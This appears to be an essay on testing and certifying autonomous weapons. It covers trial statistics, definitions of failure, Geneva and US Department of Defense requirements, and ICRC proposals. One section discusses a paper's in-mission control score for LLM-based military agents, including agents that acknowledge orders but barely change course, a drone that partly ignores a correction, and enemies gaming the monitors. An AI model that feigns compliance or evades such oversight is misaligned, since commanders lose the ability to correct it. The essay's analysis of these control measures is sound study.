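The 3/n rule assumes that the test runs resemble later use and are independent of one another. If a team flies 30 scenes 100 times each, and the scene alone determines the result, the team has effectively carried out only 30 tests. Its 3,000 runs without a failure then support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Suppose a drone's software mistakes any vehicle with a blue tarpaulin for an army truck, and one in 10,000 vehicles at the test site has a blue tarpaulin. The drone has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. An aid agency then hands out blue tarpaulins to families fleeing a battle, and the same software mistakes a fifth of the vehicles on the road for army trucks. Nobody has tampered with the drone, and the trial results are still correct for the test site.

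An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it by covering old cars with blue tarpaulins to waste the drones, or by covering a bus full of civilians and publishing the pictures. Random trials estimate how often a failure occurs by chance, not how often an enemy could cause it deliberately. An army can hire its own attackers to look for faults first. Finding none is encouraging, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to their search because their attempts aren't a random sample of wartime conditions.

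### What counts as a test, and as a failure

The people who design a trial decide whose safety it measures. If a weapon completes 3,000 runs without a failure but none of them includes someone surrendering, the record is no evidence of how the weapon would respond to surrender. Testers cannot fire live warheads at people who are really surrendering, so they have to use actors, dummies or simulations. They must also choose which armies' gestures to include, and whether any of the people represented are children or use wheelchairs.

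UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has published documents on the Geneva expert group's 2026 sessions that describe a collection of scenarios from the UN research institute UNIDIR. The scenarios place autonomous weapons in realistic operations and include questions about the law of war. A test team could start with these, but someone would still have to decide how many times to run each one. A town that makes up 1% of the runs has little effect on the overall result, even though a commander may use the weapon only there.

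Defining "failure" is also a moral decision. Suppose a weapon destroys the intended truck in all 3,000 simulated attacks but also kills a passer-by in 30 of them, and the planners had accepted up to one civilian death per attack. The reported failure rate will be zero if engineers count only missed trucks, but 1% if they count attacks that kill civilians.

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including harm to civilians beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 30 deaths might not count under this definition because the planners had accepted them, so a weapon's record can improve when its users become more willing to kill bystanders.

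### A score for control during a mission

Test results can also go out of date while a weapon is flying. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) discusses military AI agents, which use large language models to interpret orders, make plans and operate tools. Such an agent might carry out 95% of an ordered change in its behaviour during testing, but only 40% after hours of taking in false data. It may acknowledge the order and then make a new plan that barely changes its behaviour.

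Sahoo's remedy, published in March 2026, is a Control Quality Score that a computer recalculates throughout the mission. It combines six measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | Actual change in behaviour divided by the ordered change, compared with a target | 0.6 |
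| Shared beliefs | Falls with the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any important question | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | Share of a budget for irreversible actions that is still unspent | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | Falls with the time since the last status exchange | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | Fraction of the agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

The overall score is the lowest of the six component scores, so good synchronisation can't make up for an agent that ignores corrections. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves, with explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agents enforces these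 limits, so the agents can't plan around them. The system also sends small, harmless commands that look like routine ones, to check whether the agents still respond.

Sahoo illustrates the score with a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a disputed river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them treat the data as genuine. The commander tells all eight to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it.

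| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Beliefs | Irreversibility | Synchronisation | Swarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

When the score falls to 0.58, the drones lose permission to take irreversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from trusted sources. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86, and the mission continues. An inquiry must follow because the score fell below 0.6.

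The minimum rule works well here. Averaging the six measures at minute 28 would have given 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions. But Sahoo is wrong that the score captured the combined effect of two weakening measures. The score was 0.58 because of the gap in beliefs alone, and it would have been the same if the third drone had obeyed perfectly.

The arithmetic also has problems. At minute 28 Sahoo divides the third drone's correction ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but leaves the other correction ratios undivided. If this one had also been left undivided, the lowest score would have been 0.40, on the boundary of the next level. The drones had also used 29% of their irreversibility budget by then. Use of the budget can only accumulate, so that measure could not have risen from 0.71 to at least 0.86 during the recovery unless someone topped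 up the budget. Sahoo lets commanders do this, but the story doesn't mention anyone doing so. If one did, the score rose because the commander authorised more irreversible actions, and the earlier ones were no easier to undo.

Averaging within a measure can hide the errors that the minimum rule should expose. If an agent understands 99 of 100 test instructions perfectly but takes the other, "hold fire", to mean "fire", its interpretation measure is still 0.99. If one armed drone in a swarm of eight stops responding, swarm coherence is 0.875, which is high enough for normal operations unless another measure also falls.

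### Obedience to a bad order

Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop following a bus full of refugees, and it turns away completely. Its correction ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if the commander then orders it to attack the bus and it obeys. If it refused, it would score 0, the same as if control had broken down. Sahoo allows agents to refuse an order that violates built-in safety constraints, but the formula for the ratio doesn't distinguish between reasons for refusing. A score of 0 would still put the drone into its safe behaviour, so the refugees would probably survive.

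The measure of shared beliefs has a similar weakness: it counts any large disagreement as a loss of control, whoever is right. In Sahoo's story, the commander is right and the drone has false data. On USS Vincennes, resetting the computer's beliefs about the airliner's altitude to match the crew's would have raised the score but removed a correct measurement.

Sahoo calls the question of whether a system has meaningful human control unanswerable, and proposes asking instead how good the control is now and whether it is sufficient for the situation. The first can be answered with a number, but the second is still a moral question. A threshold of 0.6 answers it only if there are good reasons for choosing 0.6. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real data, and that an enemy could deliberately lower the score to make drones stop working. The paper suggests keeping the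 thresholds secret and varying them slightly. That would make such attacks harder, but it would also make it harder for a commander to predict when the drones will stop.

### Requirements in Geneva and Washington

Governments have written requirements that call for all these kinds of evidence. UNODA lists four drafts that the Geneva expert group (the GGE on LAWS) considered between December 2025 and 3 September 2026, before it adopted its final report. The December draft is detailed enough to compare with Directive 3000.09. The table sorts the main requirements of both documents by who could establish whether a weapon meets them.

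| Requirement | Text | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon stays within a defined perimeter | Geneva | Engineer |
| It can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Geneva | Engineer |
| It completes an attack within the set time and area, or stops or asks the operator | US | Engineer |
| The operator's display gives feedback on the system's status | US | Engineer |
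| People can switch it off in time, or it disables itself | Geneva | Both |
| Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects | Geneva | Both |
| It works as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy | US | Both |
| The design minimises failures that could cause unintended engagements | US | Both |
| States reduce unintended bias and automation bias | Geneva | Both |
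| Attacks respect distinction, proportionality and precautions | Geneva, US | Judgement of law or value |
| A person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Geneva | Judgement of law or value |
| Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment | US | Judgement of law or value |
| People remain accountable for their decisions | Geneva | Judgement of law or value |

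Even the first four rows can be tested only after somebody has chosen the perimeter, the time limit or the parameters. The word "significantly" also leaves room for dispute. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey said it understood the rule on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised. A drone that fires at a soldier aiming at it might comply under Turkey's reading.

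Each row marked "both" contains an engineering question and a moral one. An engineer can measure how long a weapon takes to switch off, but whether four seconds is "in time" depends on who might die during those seconds. The 3/n rule does not cover the requirement to work against an adapting enemy, because no fixed set of trials represents an enemy who has seen the results.

The Geneva draft makes compliance with the law of war mandatory, but it uses "should" for most of the measures an engineer could check. A state could accept every binding sentence and still treat the perimeter, the off switch and the realistic simulations as advice. Løvold calls the report the group finally adopted in September "heavily watered-down". States may return to these questions, since November's conference left the content of the new instrument open.

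The American directive relies more on procedure. Senior officials must normally confirm that an autonomous weapon meets the requirements before the military can field it. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, including systems like Patriot, are exempt from this review. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for other weapons too, but not the legal review. Keeping the legal review seems the right priority, but a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon can spare civilians if nobody has measured how it behaves around them.

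### Which system did the engineers test?

A certificate must also identify what it covers. The group's December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. The September report refers more loosely to a combination of weapons and components "operating together", as the lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group's chair said the new wording has the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts that identify, check and attack a target may change from day to day. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination will make up the weapon.

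This would make testing much more expensive. Ten sensors, four analysis programs and five weapons can form 200 different chains, and giving each chain 3,000 clean runs would take 600,000 runs. Testing each part separately would take fewer runs, but it can miss failures that occur only when the parts are used together. The Black Hawks' radios and the F-15s' radios all worked, but the two sets could not communicate with each other.

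### Weapons with unpredictable effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep a ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It also supports requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as well as tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC regards these rules as putting into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

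"Predictable" can describe a weapon's overall failure rate or the effects of a particular attack. If a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle in 1% of cases, year after year, its failure rate is predictable, but nobody can tell in advance which attacks will go wrong or who will be in the vehicle. A commander needs to anticipate the effects of a specific attack in a specific place, and the overall failure rate helps only if that place resembles the trials. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation observed during the experts' work on their draft report that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. It thought a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This is a sensible test, and it makes the required standard depend on the decision a person has to make.

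The same delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the rule on simulations. Without it, a state could satisfy the rule with a simulation in which every vehicle is a tank.

The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers is a lawful target only while it does so, and it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon strikes. The limit would also make test results more useful, since a tank's appearance and legal status change much less between the trial and the attack than those of a bus. The December draft restricted targets to "military objects", but that restriction was gone by July, and the ICRC asked states to restore it in the stricter form.

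The ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces and criminals might acquire them. Better trial results could weaken the first argument but not the second, because a weapon that identifies people more reliably is also more useful to a criminal.

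Limiting targets to military objects would not have saved the crew with the white sheet, because they were sitting in a military radar truck. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the presence of people, but the captain's drone reacted to a radar signal.

### Why a commander needs engineering evidence

Moral control depends partly on what would happen if the facts or the commander's judgement changed. The commander can't learn this by looking at a weapon on its launcher or from one successful attack. Proofs and trials are the best evidence of how the weapon would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that a system's response to moral reasons be demonstrable and verifiable.

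A commander also needs test evidence of a weapon's accuracy to judge proportionality. Suppose a school stands 60 metres from an ammunition store, and the warhead kills people within 20 metres of where it lands. The children are in danger if the weapon misses by 40 metres in their direction. The strike is hard to justify if that happens once in ten attacks, but it may well be lawful if it happens once in 100,000. However conscientious the commander is, she can't tell which case she is in without measurements, so she can't properly make the moral judgement.

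Officers exercised moral control for centuries before anyone issued certificates, but they had other evidence to rely on. An artillery officer relies on long experience of where shells land, which is a kind of trial record. Officers also learn what their soldiers are like by living and training with them. A commander has no such experience with a classifier that received new software last night, so she depends much more on formal tests.

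An abort link that nobody has tested may still work, and if it does, an operator who uses it will save the same lives as she would with a tested one. Her power to stop the attack depends on whether the link works, but she needs evidence that it works to reasonably rely on it when she launches. A commander who launches without that evidence is gambling with other people's lives, even if the link turns out to work perfectly.

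### How a certificate can make a weapon more dangerous

People who trust a certificate may check the weapon less. Suppose an uncertified weapon selects a wrong target in 1% of cases, and a wary operator stops 80% of those mistakes. Wrongful strikes then occur in 0.2% of cases. Engineers halve the weapon's error rate to 0.5% and certify it. If the operator relaxes and stops only 40% of the mistakes, wrongful strikes rise to 0.3% of cases, even though the weapon has improved and the certificate is accurate.

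This effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still undergoing tests, although the extensively tested adviser was no more likely to be right. The disputed account of Lavender would fit the same pattern, since it describes hasty reviews after the army approved the system.

Manufacturers also have an incentive to design products specifically to pass tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes only during the test. An arms maker can get a similar result without cheating. If its engineers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes the same 3,000 scenes, its score on those scenes no longer measures how well it will do elsewhere.

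Outsiders can seldom check the evidence behind a weapon's certificate. The December draft only encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, and mentions security and commercial secrets as limits. Turkey told the expert group that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Without that access, other governments and the people living near the target would have to trust a certificate from the army that wants to use the weapon.

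Weapons still need just as much testing, but a certificate should not replace the judgment of the person using the weapon. It can help that person by stating what the tests left out. A certificate for the captain's drone might read: "In 3,000 flights over open country, every warhead landed within five metres of a radar signal. No flight included people surrendering." The captain would learn from the first sentence that the guidance works, and from the second that she had no evidence about what the drone would do if the crew hung out a white sheet.
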